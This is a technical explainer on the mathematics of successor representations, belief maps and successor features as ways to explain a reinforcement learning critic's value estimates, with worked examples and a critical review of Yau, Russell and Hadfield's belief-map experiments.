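# Belief maps and successor features as explanations of a trained critic's values

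## Value as expected future visits multiplied by reward

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions that earn it numerical rewards. Many agents contain a critic, a learned function that takes the agent's current situation and estimates the reward still to come. This estimate is a single number, so it doesn't show which future events it depends on. Multiplying the number of times the agent is expected to visit each place by the reward there, then adding the results, also gives the expected reward. Researchers call the list of expected visits a successor representation, a belief map or successor features, among other names, depending on how they define and obtain it. Some have proposed such lists as explanations of what a trained critic's estimate represents.

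### States, rewards and critics

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as the square it occupies in a maze. The mathematics below assumes that this description is complete, so the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the agent's next move. An action is a move available to the agent. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance. A task may come in episodes that end or may run forever.

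The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of γ with a corridor of three squares and a reward of 1 at the far end. If γ is 0, only the move from the last square into the goal has any value. If γ is 1, every move in every square is worth 1, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't indicate which way to go. If γ is 0.9, the moves towards the goal are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which favours the shortest path.

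The true value of a state is the total discounted reward that the policy collects from there on average. A Q-value is the same quantity for a state and a given first action, with the policy choosing every action after that. A critic estimates one or the other. In some agents a separate component picks the actions and the critic only evaluates them, while in others the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In both cases the critic's output is only an estimate, and early in training it can be very far from the true value.

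The most direct way to train a critic is to run the policy to the end of an episode, add up the discounted rewards and move the estimate towards the total. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, set out an alternative that earlier programs, including Samuel's checkers player, had already used in particular cases. It compares each prediction with the next prediction and does not wait for the final outcome. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. Temporal-difference learning then makes the change

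V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The target, r + γV(s′), contains the critic's own current estimate for the next state. Using an existing estimate as part of the training target for another one is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every single step, at the price of learning partly from its own errors. If the critic is a table with one entry per state, the procedure converges to the true values under suitable conditions. Murphy warns that it may diverge once a nonlinear approximator, such as a neural network, replaces the table.

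### From a sum over time to a sum over places

Fix a policy and let P be the transition table under it: the entry P(s, s′) is the probability that an agent now in s will be in s′ one step later. Let r(s) be the average reward on leaving s (if the reward depends on the action, average over the actions the policy might pick). The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. Written for all states at once, with V and r as columns of numbers, this is the Bellman equation:

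V = r + γPV

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Hence

V = M r, with M = (I − γP)⁻¹

So far this is only a way of solving a set of linear equations with one unknown per state, and textbooks present it as such. The reason for caring about M in its own right appears when one substitutes the Bellman equation into itself over and over:

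V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = (I + γP + γ²P² + …) r

The entry of P^t in row s and column s′ is the probability that the agent is in s′ exactly t steps after it was in s. Because γ is below 1, the terms shrink fast enough for the series to have a finite sum. Multiplying that sum by I − γP cancels everything except I, so the sum is the inverse above, which is M. Each entry of M therefore has a plain meaning:

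M(s, s′) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t × (probability of being in s′ after t steps, starting from s)

M(s, s′) is the expected occupancy of s′, meaning the discounted number of visits the agent will make to s′ on average when it starts in s. The value of s is the sum, over all states s′, of M(s, s′) × r(s′). This equation is exact for the true value, but a critic's output might not satisfy it.

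An occupancy is a count rather than a probability, so it can exceed 1 when the agent keeps coming back. It depends heavily on the policy. In a maze illustration from *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), reprinted by Murphy, an agent that moves at random has an occupancy of 5.97 for a neighbouring square and 0.16 for a more distant one. With the best policy for reaching the goal in the same maze, the two squares have occupancies of 1.0 and 0.66, because the agent walks through each once on its way.

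Papers differ on whether expected visits include the current state, which causes trouble when comparing them. The definition above includes it, as does *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017). Murphy and Carvalho and colleagues start counting from the next state, which changes the formula to M = P(I − γP)⁻¹ and attaches each reward to arriving in a state instead of leaving it. The values are the same as long as rewards and visits follow the same convention.

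### Three states in a row

Take three states, A, B and C, which follow one another in that order, after which the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent receives a reward of 10 on leaving C and nothing on leaving A or B. There is no chance involved, and the whole of M fits in a small table:

| Starting from | Occupancy of A | Occupancy of B | Occupancy of C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
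| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

An agent in A is there now, which counts as 1. It will be in B after one step, which counts as 0.9, and in C after two, which counts as 0.81. Multiplying these by the rewards 0, 0 and 10 and adding up gives 8.1. The Bellman equation gives the same answer by a shorter route, as 0 + 0.9 × 9. (Under the other convention the row for A would read 0, 1 and 0.9, and the reward would belong to a fourth, final state with an occupancy of 0.81. The value would still be 8.1.)

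An agent can learn this table in the same way as it learns values. M satisfies M = I + γPM, which is the Bellman equation with I in the place of r. Read column by column, this means that the occupancies of a state j are themselves values, namely the values in an imaginary task that pays 1 for each visit to j and nothing for anything else. So temporal-difference learning applies, with a visit indicator where the reward used to be:

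M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α [ 1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j) ], for every state j

Here 1(s = j) equals 1 if s is the state j and 0 otherwise. In *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context*, Gershman, Moore and colleagues (2012) explain the bracket as the gap between predicted and observed visits, although they start the count at the next state. A positive error means that the predicted number of future visits to j was too low, so the update raises the entry. They also point out that one could estimate P from experience and invert the matrix, but the inversion takes a lot of computation, while the update needs only one observed step at a time. The update does not use reward. The table is much larger than a list of values, since a task with a thousand states has a thousand values and a million occupancies.

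Here is what the two rules do in the three-state chain if all entries start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and the agent updates each state as it leaves it:

| After episode | Learned occupancies from A (of A, B, C) | Learned values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| 2 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 9, 10 |
| 3 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 8.1, 9, 10 |

The reward reaches C's value in the first episode, B's in the second and A's in the third. In each of these episodes, the row for A extends one state further into the future. A learning rate of 1 works here only because the chain has no randomness. If the transitions were random, the rate would have to be smaller so that the estimates average over the possible outcomes, and learning would take longer.

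### What the single number leaves out

Someone who knows only that A has a value of 8.1 cannot tell where the reward comes from. A reward of 8.1 on leaving A would produce the same value, and so would 9 on leaving B, or 1.8 on leaving A followed by 7 on leaving B. Listing each state's expected visits multiplied by its reward distinguishes these cases. In the chain as given, the products are 1 × 0 for A, 0.9 × 0 for B and 0.81 × 10 for C, so all of the value comes from C.

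A critic keeps no such record because it learns by bootstrapping. When the agent steps from A to B, the training target for A is 0 + 0.9 × 9, where 9 is the critic's value for B. That 9 came from C, one step further on, but the update uses only the total and would be identical if the agent received a reward of 9 at B itself. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) describes the Q-value as a bottleneck because it measures how good an action is but leaves out how or why the agent came to that figure.

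The loss also matters in practice, when rewards change. Suppose the reward at C falls from 10 to 2. If the occupancies are known, one multiplication gives the new value of A, 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. A critic trained by temporal differences still returns 8.1 for A, and under the same settings as before, the change takes three more episodes to reach A. Russek and colleagues use this contrast to study how animals adjust when a distant reward loses its worth, which stored long-run values cannot reflect without new experience. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026), an agent learns to cross a grid while avoiding cells that carry a cost. When those cells move, the agent can apply the new costs to its existing predictions instead of relearning everything.

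The list has its own limits, because M is also a stored long-run sum. If a wall goes up between B and C, the row for A will still show 0.81 for C until enough new experience corrects it. Carvalho and colleagues note that M discards individual transitions much as a value discards individual rewards. An occupancy of 0.81 could mean a guaranteed visit two steps from now or a 90 per cent chance of a visit on the next step, so the list shows where the reward is but not the path to it.

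The table M is usually called the successor representation and comes from Dayan (1993), *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Dayan wanted estimates learned in one state to carry over to states with similar successors, and was not trying to explain a critic. Nearby states can have very different successors, as when two squares are close together on a floor plan but separated by a wall. If each state's row of M serves as its description, states with similar futures get similar descriptions, and a value learned for one is a sensible first guess for the other. Dayan showed that temporal-difference learning can produce such descriptions and illustrated the result on a navigation task. The matrix itself is older. Gershman and colleagues call it essentially identical to the fundamental matrix in the theory of Markov chains, which are memoryless random processes.

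In all of these uses, M describes an environment and a policy, while a critic also reflects any errors left by its training. Suppose a critic for the three-state chain returns 6 for A because training stopped too early. The occupancies from A are still 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and multiplying them by the rewards still gives 8.1, so they are correct for the chain but don't explain the critic's 6. Explaining it requires a different list. Yau and colleagues learn one alongside the critic, called a belief map, which changes whenever the critic changes. Another approach is to fit a list to the fixed critic after training, often using successor features, which replace visits to single states with chosen properties of states. In both cases, the question is whether the list describes the critic or only the chain.

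## Belief maps learned alongside the critic

A critic that returns 6 for state A reached that number through a particular sequence of updates, so a list that explains the 6 has to reflect the same sequence. Yau and colleagues obtain such a list from a second table, the belief map H, which they update every time the critic changes. Their critic is a table of Q-values, with one number for each state-action pair. H has a row for each pair, and each row has one entry for every pair in the task. The entries of the row H(s, a) stand for the discounted number of times the agent will take each action in each state if it begins by taking a in s. The map counts pairs instead of states because the reward may depend on the action.

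### The update rules

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′. Q-learning, a standard form of temporal-difference learning, looks up the action with the highest current Q-value in s′. Call that action a*. The two tables then change together:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a row with a 1 at the pair (s, a) and zeros elsewhere. The first line changes one number and the second changes a full row.

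The second line is almost the update for the successor representation. However, the belief map must be updated on the transition that the critic has just used, with the same α, γ and next action a*. A successor representation can be learned with a different learning rate from the critic's and from other experience, and still end up with the right occupancies. Only the critic determines a*, and the agent never uses H to choose its actions, so adding the map doesn't change what the agent learns.

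A small complication arises when two actions in s′ have equal Q-values. The critic's target is the same whichever action is treated as the best, but the map's target depends on the choice because H copies the chosen action's row. The map therefore reflects an arbitrary choice between two equally good routes, while the critic does not.

The Monte Carlo version waits for the end of the episode and uses the rewards that the agent actually collected. For the pair at step t,

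Q(s_t, a_t) ← Q(s_t, a_t) + α [ r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … − Q(s_t, a_t) ]

H(s_t, a_t) ← H(s_t, a_t) + α [ 1(s_t, a_t) + γ1(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + γ²1(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}) + … − H(s_t, a_t) ]

(The printed formula for H discounts from the start of the episode instead of from step t, which looks like a slip and would make no difference with γ = 1.) The two versions can produce different maps for the same task. During training the agent sometimes tries random actions, and the Monte Carlo map counts whatever followed. The Q-learning map continues from a*, the action with the highest estimated value, even when the agent did something else.

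Double Q-learning guards against a known bias. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to give too high a number, so the agent keeps two critics, A and B, and updates one of them at random. When it updates A, critic A chooses the next action and critic B supplies its value. In Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *Supplementary Materials for ‘What Did You Think Would Happen?’*, each critic has its own map and the maps follow the same crossover:

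Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [ r + γQ_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a) ]

H_A(s, a) ← H_A(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH_B(s′, a*) − H_A(s, a) ]

where a* is the best action in s′ according to Q_A. Swapping A and B gives the other case.

### Why the map agrees with the critic

Let R be the list of rewards, one for each pair, and let H(s, a)·R be the sum of the row's entries, each multiplied by its reward. Yau and colleagues prove that if both tables start at zero, this reconstructed value equals the critic's output, H(s, a)·R = Q(s, a), for every pair after every update. They call this property consistency.

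The proof is by induction. Before training, both sides are zero. Now suppose that the equation holds for all pairs just before some update, and multiply the new row by R:

new H(s, a)·R = (1 − α) H(s, a)·R + α [ 1(s, a)·R + γH(s′, a*)·R ]

= (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a*) ]

= new Q(s, a)

The second line follows from applying the assumption to both (s, a) and (s′, a*), and from 1(s, a)·R = r. No other row of H and no other Q-value changes, so the equation still holds everywhere. In the Monte Carlo case, multiplying the discounted visits by R gives the discounted rewards directly. For double Q-learning, one assumes the equation for both critics, and the same three lines hold.

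The argument holds even if the learning rate is poorly chosen, the experience is unrepresentative or training is too short. If a critic is trained on misleading data, its map still matches the critic exactly, which is desirable in an explanation of the critic but undesirable in a forecast.

It does need zero initial values, or at least a start at which the two sides already match. To see what happens otherwise, let D(s, a) be the gap H(s, a)·R − Q(s, a). Subtracting one update from the other makes the rewards cancel:

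D(s, a) ← (1 − α) D(s, a) + αγD(s′, a*)

If the gap starts at zero, it stays there. But programmers sometimes start a critic at high values to encourage exploration. If every Q-value starts at 5 and the map starts at zero, the gap starts at −5 and fades only as new experience replaces the starting values. Starting the map after the critic has already learned something also creates a gap. Yau and colleagues note that a randomly initialised map may not satisfy the equation, though they expect it to converge to the true visit counts.

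The state and action must also determine the reward. Suppose leaving C gave a reward of 0 or 20, decided by a coin toss. The list R could only hold the average, 10. With a learning rate of 1, the critic's value for C would become 0 or 20 after each episode, while the reconstructed value stayed at 10.

The last condition is that both the critic and the map are tables. Yau and colleagues point out that neural networks start from random weights, so the equation is false before training begins. The induction step also fails, because adjusting a network's weights for one pair changes its outputs for others, and the two networks change in different ways. The algebra still works, with weights in place of table entries, if the critic and the map are both weighted sums of the same fixed features, start at zero and use the plain updates above. This guarantee doesn't extend to two separate networks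 with several layers.

For a deep Q-network (DQN), a critic in the form of a neural network, they train a second network to reduce the loss

L(θ_H) = average over transitions of ‖ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*; θ_H⁻) − H(s, a; θ_H) ‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences over all entries of the row. θ_H is the map network's weights, and θ_H⁻ is an older copy, kept fixed for a while so that the target doesn't change at every step. The critic network chooses a*. (The printed version has s where s′ belongs.) Yau and colleagues expect the map network to settle near a minimum of its loss just as the critic network settles near a minimum of its own, but this doesn't guarantee that the two networks' outputs match.

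### Three episodes by hand

The chain of states A, B and C shows how a map can agree with a critic while both are wrong about the world. Each state has a single action, so a state-action pair is just a state. As before, the discount factor is 0.9 and the only reward is 10 on leaving C, but the learning rate is now 0.5. The agent updates each state when leaving it.

| After episode | Row for A (entries for A, B, C) | Row for B | Row for C | Q-values of A, B, C |
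|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 5 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.225, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0.225 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 2.25, 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.875, 0.45, 0.101 | 0, 0.875, 0.45 | 0, 0, 0.875 | 1.01, 4.5, 8.75 |

When A is updated in the third episode, the critic's value moves halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 2.25, which gives 1.0125. The map moves halfway from (0.75, 0.225, 0) to (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0.75, 0.225), which gives (0.875, 0.45, 0.10125). Multiplying the map's last entry by 10 also gives 1.0125.

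The true value of A is 8.1, so the critic's estimate is far too low. The belief map's entry for C is about 0.1 instead of 0.81, which accounts for the whole shortfall. Very little of the reward at C has propagated to the critic's value for A.

### What the word "belief" refers to

After three episodes, the entry for A in A's own row is 0.875. This is not a sensible belief about where the agent is, since an agent that starts in A is certainly in A, but a result of the training procedure. Each update gives weight α to the newest target and multiplies the weight of everything older by 1 − α. After three updates with α = 0.5, the zeros in the starting table still have a weight of 0.125, so the entry is 0.875 instead of 1.

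The same calculation applies to the rest of the row. H(s, a) is a weighted average of past targets, and each target includes the next state's row as it was when the target was computed. The map therefore chains together transitions that the agent experienced, sometimes in combinations that never occurred within a single episode. Both the map and the critic's values can also retain traces of a policy that the agent has since abandoned, if the agent hasn't returned to that part of the task to overwrite them. Yau and colleagues similarly describe the map as a sum of past events weighted by their importance in learning the Q-values.

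Yau and colleagues also use more psychological language. Their explanations concern the "intended outcome" of an action, and they cite the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that around 70 per cent of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions. Most explanations of reinforcement learning agents at the time highlighted which parts of the current situation had triggered an action, whereas Yau and colleagues wanted to show what was supposed to happen next. But they explicitly say they aren't trying to understand the internal computations behind a Q-value, and a table of Q-values contains no plan or representation of the future for a map to read out. "Intention" here means the future visits that the Q-values are based on. Deleting H after training would not change the agent's behaviour, which helps to explain why a reviewer of their paper asked for evidence that the maps show intent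 at all.

They use the word "confidence" for the colours in some of their pictures, but the entries are counts and can exceed 1, so the word needs similar care.

### What the map adds to forward simulation

An easier way to find out where a trained agent is going is to run it and record the states it visits. A researcher puts the agent in a state, makes it take the action in question, and lets it follow its policy to the end of the episode. If chance plays a part, the researcher repeats this many times and averages the results. Jasper van der Waa and colleagues had proposed explanations of this kind in 2018. The method needs no second table and no access to the agent's training, but it does need a simulator or some safe way of running the agent repeatedly from the same state.

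One of the reviewers of Yau and colleagues' paper asked what a belief map offers beyond simulating the agent. For a well-trained agent in a fixed environment, it adds almost nothing. If the critic has converged to the true values and the map to the true occupancies, simulating the agent's best actions many times gives the same numbers.

In the published version, Yau and colleagues answer that forward simulation, which shows what the policy does now, can differ from the belief map, which shows what the critic learned during training. This can happen when the environment has changed since training, for example because other agents in it behave differently. It can also happen when the learning method has a systematic bias, or when the agent learned from an unrepresentative replay buffer, the store of past transitions that it samples from during training.

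Yau and colleagues demonstrate belief maps on blackjack, in which a player asks for more cards (hits) or stops (sticks), and loses by going over 21 (going bust). They compare a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed replay buffer. In their example, the dealer shows a 5, the player's cards add up to 7, and the player hits. For each agent, they plot the expected visits from forward simulation and from the belief map. The badly trained agent's map puts more weight on going bust, and Yau and colleagues think this is why that agent tends to stick too early.

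Suppose, for example, that the buffer contains only two hits on a hand of 15, with no ace counting as 11, and both went bust. After long enough training on this data, the critic values hitting on 15 as a certain loss, and the map shows a bust with an entry of nearly 1. In the real game, only a card of 7 or higher busts the hand, which is 7 of the 13 card values, or about 54 per cent. A simulation that makes the agent hit on 15 deals fresh cards, so it produces the correct 54 per cent but doesn't explain why the agent refuses to hit.

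The reviewer welcomed the blackjack figure as evidence that one can engineer a case where the critic's expectations differ from the environment, but wanted experiments showing that this matters in realistic settings. The meta-review of Yau and colleagues' paper made the same complaint about an assumption it considered central. The published figure compares one good agent with one bad one, and doesn't give the buffer size or measure the distance between the plots. It shows that such mismatches are possible and that a map can expose them, but the paper has no data on how often they occur in agents that people actually train.

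Unlike simulation, the map also has to be learned from the first update, so it can't be used for an agent already trained without one. Yau and colleagues argue that, in general, no method applied after training could replace it.

### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

Yau and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning environments. In all three, the agent took random actions with a probability that fell during training.

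Blackjack breaks one of the theorem's conditions. A player who sticks on 17 may win or lose depending on the dealer's cards, so the pair "17, stick" has no single reward. Yau and colleagues fixed this by adding four outcome states (bust, won, drew and lost) and attaching the rewards to them. They assumed an infinite supply of cards and trained the agent for 500,000 episodes with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. The map for hitting on 10 against a dealer's 7 looks as a blackjack player would expect. It is strongest at the starting hand, which every future must include. It has another peak at 20, because tens and face cards all count as 10, making 10 the most common draw. Low totals get little weight, since few sequences of cards pass through them.

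In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Yau and colleagues divided these four quantities into 3, 3, 6 and 3 ranges, which makes 162 states. The table-based agent used α = 0.1 and γ = 1, with episodes of at most 200 steps. They also trained a DQN and a separate network for its map, which they called a deep belief network (unrelated to the older type of neural network with the same name).

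The cartpole maps spread over many more states than the forward simulations do. A simulation traces one narrow path, and repeating it from the same starting point gives the same path, because the physics involves no chance. Yau and colleagues believe the maps spread because the state ranges are coarse, so many different positions of the cart and pole fall into the same one of the 162 states and lead to different outcomes. That seems right, and it means the critic has too little information to predict a single path, even though the physics allows only one. The spread comes from how they described the state to the agent, so it isn't evidence of a fault in its training.

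In the taxi task, a car drives around obstacles on a small grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. Early in an episode, the map shows several possible routes at once, with the outward and return journeys overlapping. As the taxi gets closer to its goal, the map narrows to a single shortest path. Yau and colleagues show this for a table-based agent and for a DQN trained for 100,000 episodes.

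Yau and colleagues give the discount factor for the table-based taxi agent as γ = 1 in the main text and 0.9 in the supplement, but their printed Q-values show that they used 0.9. In Taxi, the reward is −1 for each ordinary step and 20 for a delivery. If k ordinary steps come before the delivery, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a value of 30 × 0.9^k − 10. With k = 5, 3 and 13, this comes to 7.7147, 11.87 and −2.3744, which are the values printed for the best action in three different states. With γ = 1, they would all have been whole numbers.

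### Comparing two actions

An agent's choice is easier to understand beside the alternative it rejected. Yau and colleagues take the best action a⁰ and the second-best a¹ in a state and subtract one row of the map from the other:

G = H(s, a⁰) − H(s, a¹)

Where the theorem holds, multiplying G by the rewards gives the difference between the two Q-values. A large entry in G affects this difference only if that pair carries a reward or penalty. In blackjack, for a hand of 17 against a dealer's 9, the comparison shows that the losing outcomes after a hit outweigh the consequences of sticking. For a hand of 10 against a 7, it shows that hitting is better.

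In one of the taxi examples, the map shows something that the Q-values can't. Moving east has a Q-value of 7.7147 and moving south 7.0777, and the rows for the two actions show separate routes to the same goal. Yau and colleagues describe these routes as distinct but equally good, but equally good routes should have equal Q-values. A converged estimate would be 7.7147 for a route with five steps before the delivery and 5.943 for one with six, so 7.0777 is presumably an estimate that had not yet converged. In a DQN example, the two values are closer, at 14.9908 for south and 14.9858 for west. In another state, the DQN's values are 17.9323 and 15.9981, and the supplement labels the worse action "bounce back". One would expect a difference of about 2 from driving one square away and returning, with a penalty of 1 per step.

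The cartpole comparisons are less reassuring. For the state that Yau and colleagues number 79, the Monte Carlo agent's map supports pushing right, and they explain in the caption that pushing left risks drifting towards the edges. The Q-learning agent's map supports pushing left in the same state, and they explain that pushing right leads to states where the agent may fail. Because the agents are different, both maps may be correct descriptions of their own critics. But a reader who saw only one of them would probably have found it convincing and learned little about which push is better.

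### How much of this was measured

Yau and colleagues multiplied the learned maps by the rewards in each environment and confirmed that this recovered the Q-values. For cartpole, they print the original and recovered tables side by side, for both Q-learning and Monte Carlo, and report that the two are identical apart from floating-point rounding. The theorem already guarantees this match when values are stored in tables, so the result mainly shows that their code is correct.

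In cartpole, this check is also a weak test of the map's contents. The environment gives a reward of 1 for every step, so multiplying by the rewards just adds up the row, and any row with the right total would pass, wherever it placed the visits. The theorem is no stronger here, because it fixes only one weighted sum per row. The shared update is what ties the individual entries to the critic's history.

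For the neural networks, Yau and colleagues present only visual evidence. They show maps for the cartpole and taxi DQNs, and describe the taxi comparisons as noticeably fuzzier than those of the table-based agent but similar in what they convey. They don't report how far the reconstructed values are from the DQN's own outputs. The training settings give some reason to expect a difference. Both networks used gradient clipping, which caps large corrections, and the Huber loss, which makes big errors count for less than squaring them would. Neither preserves the proportionality that the proof depends on.

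For taxi, Yau and colleagues list 500 output units for the map network, one for each state, but their caption describes an output covering pairs of states and actions. A map over states alone could not reproduce the Q-values directly, because the reward for a delivery depends on the action. The pictures only show where the car goes, so a map over states is enough for them. Even for the table-based agents, the comparison pictures rescale the maps to run from 0 to 1, so the colours don't show the size of a contribution.

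### What a full map costs

For a task with N state-action pairs, the critic stores N numbers and the map stores N². Cartpole has 162 states and two actions, which makes 324 pairs and 104,976 map entries. Each time the critic changes one number, 324 map entries may have to change. Double Q-learning needs two maps, or 209,952 entries. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, which makes 3,000 pairs and nine million entries. The destination never changes during an episode, so entries that link states with different destinations are always zero, which leaves 2.25 million others.

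A modern computer could easily handle all of this, but the map grows steeply as the ranges get finer, even for a task as simple as cartpole. Dividing each of cartpole's four quantities into ten ranges would give 10,000 states. With two actions, pushing the cart left or right, there would be 20,000 state-action pairs and a map of 400 million entries.

A network doesn't have to store the table, but in these experiments it saved no space. Based on the layer sizes in Yau and colleagues, the cartpole critic has about 68,000 adjustable weights. Its map network has about 4 million, which is roughly 60 times as many as the critic and 38 times the number of entries in the table it was meant to approximate.

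Yau and colleagues accept that the method works best on problems that are easy to draw and small enough to solve with tables. To get around this, they suggest predicting a limited set of human concepts instead of complete states, though they didn't test the idea. For example, a chess program could explain a move by predicting that a knight will later be pinned.

### Later uses

Six years on, researchers mostly cite the belief map as an earlier approach. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, groups it with four other works that explain an action through the sequence of states expected to follow. The survey reprints the taxi pictures and adds no new test. Only 55 of the 238 papers it covers compare their explanations with those of another method, so belief maps are not unusual in lacking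 such a comparison.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) mentions the belief map among existing ways to split up a value, but it splits predictions by time instead. Its method predicts the expected reward or the chance of some event at each future step, up to a fixed limit. These predictions show when rewards or events are expected, which a belief map can't show because it adds all future visits together.

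Direct reuse of the update is hard to find. Lambertini and Landini, in *RL FinalProject*, reimplemented the method for a university course in 2020/21 and produced maps for cartpole and taxi. They also aimed to improve it in large and complex environments, but their project page gives no figures for the results.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions* (Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi, 2023) describes the most closely related method. It argues that a network predicting every future pair may fail to learn on problems with many combinations of states. In its method, the user defines a few kinds of transition, such as accidents in different areas of a power grid, and one additional critic is trained for each kind. Each additional critic's target includes the original agent's value for the next state, which ties its estimates to that agent. The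 user gets a few Q-values, one for each kind of next event, instead of a map with thousands of entries. But these values distinguish only the next event, and a single number from the original critic still covers everything after it.

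## Successor features: predicting features instead of states

A full belief map takes nine million entries for a task as small as Taxi, and for many agents nobody could list all the state-action pairs. A robot's speed and joint angles vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states. An agent that sees through a camera may never receive exactly the same image twice, so a new image would usually have no row in the table. Carvalho and colleagues add that many practical agents learn their own descriptions of states, so there is no settled list of things to count.

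In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) describe each step by a few numbers, called features, and predict how much of each the agent will accumulate. They wanted agents to reuse what they had learned when the rewards changed but the environment stayed the same. This prediction can also explain a value much more briefly, as long as the features capture whatever earns the reward.

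### From visits to feature sums

Let φ(s, a, s′) be a list of d features of the step in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. Suppose there is a list of weights w, one for each feature, such that

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w

This means that multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up gives the reward. The successor features of a state-action pair are the expected discounted sums of the features:

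ψ(s, a) = average of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

Here φ_t is the feature list at step t, when the agent starts with a in s and then follows its policy. The weights are the same at every step, so they can be taken outside the sum:

ψ(s, a)·w = average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Q(s, a)

Each component of ψ is a general value function, a prediction of the discounted sum of some chosen signal. If there is one feature for each possible transition, equal to 1 when that transition happens and 0 otherwise, ψ becomes a successor representation and w becomes the list of rewards.

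In Taxi, two features are enough for ordinary driving. One is 1 on each ordinary step and the other is 1 on a delivery, with weights −1 and 20. With γ = 0.9, the successor features depend only on how many ordinary steps come before the delivery:

| Ordinary steps before delivery | ψ for steps | ψ for deliveries | ψ·w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0951 | 0.5905 | 7.7147 |
| 6 | 4.6856 | 0.5314 | 5.9432 |
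| 13 | 7.4581 | 0.2542 | −2.3744 |

The values in the first and last rows are Q-values that Yau and colleagues printed for their table-based agent. For Taxi's 3,000 state-action pairs, ψ has 6,000 numbers instead of nine million. It no longer shows the route, so two different five-step routes have identical successor features. It still separates the penalty for driving from the discounted reward for arriving.

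Barreto and colleagues point out that, even in the tabular case, only transitions with a non-zero reward need a feature. In the three-state chain from the first section, the single feature "leaving C" reproduces every value exactly.

### When the features miss part of the reward

Taxi also has a penalty of 10 for trying to pick up a passenger who isn't there. Suppose the two features above treat such an attempt as an ordinary step. An agent that wastes one move this way and then takes the five-step route has a true value of −10 + 0.9 × 7.7147 = −3.0568. Its successor features are those in the six-step row, so the reconstructed value is 5.9432, which is too high by 9.

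To see where the 9 comes from, write e = r − φ·w for the part of the reward that the features miss. Substituting r = φ·w + e into the definition of Q gives

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w + average of e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …

So the reconstruction misses exactly the discounted sum of the reward errors. In the taxi example the only error is −9, on the first step. If no single error is larger than ε in size, the total is at most

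ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the bound for the taxi is 90, ten times the actual error, because it allows for a penalty on every step forever. Errors of opposite signs can also cancel. But a small error that has the same sign on every step adds up to the full bound, which is a hundred times the one-step error when γ = 0.99.

The bound above compares the reconstructed value with the true value. A similar one holds for a critic that is still wrong about the world, if both the critic and ψ are tables that start at zero and learn in step, as a belief map does. Let D again be the gap between the reconstructed value and the critic's output, here ψ·w − Q. It changes as it did for belief maps, apart from a new term in e:

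D(s, a) ← (1 − α) D(s, a) + α [ γD(s′, a*) − e ]

If every gap is at most ε/(1 − γ) before the update, the new gap is at most (1 − α)ε/(1 − γ) + α[γε/(1 − γ) + ε], which equals ε/(1 − γ). Every gap starts at zero, so every gap stays within this bound throughout training.

Some rewards can't be written as a weighted sum of the given features. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, give the example of a reward exp(−(φ − a)²), which is highest when a feature φ is near a preferred value a. Suppose that a = 2 and φ can only be 1, 2 or 3, which gives rewards of 0.37, 1 and 0.37. One policy keeps φ at 2 forever. Another tosses a fair coin at every step to set φ to 1 or 3. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted sum of φ, which is ψ, is 20 for both policies, but their true values are 10 and 3.68. No function of ψ, linear or not, can therefore give the correct value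 for both.

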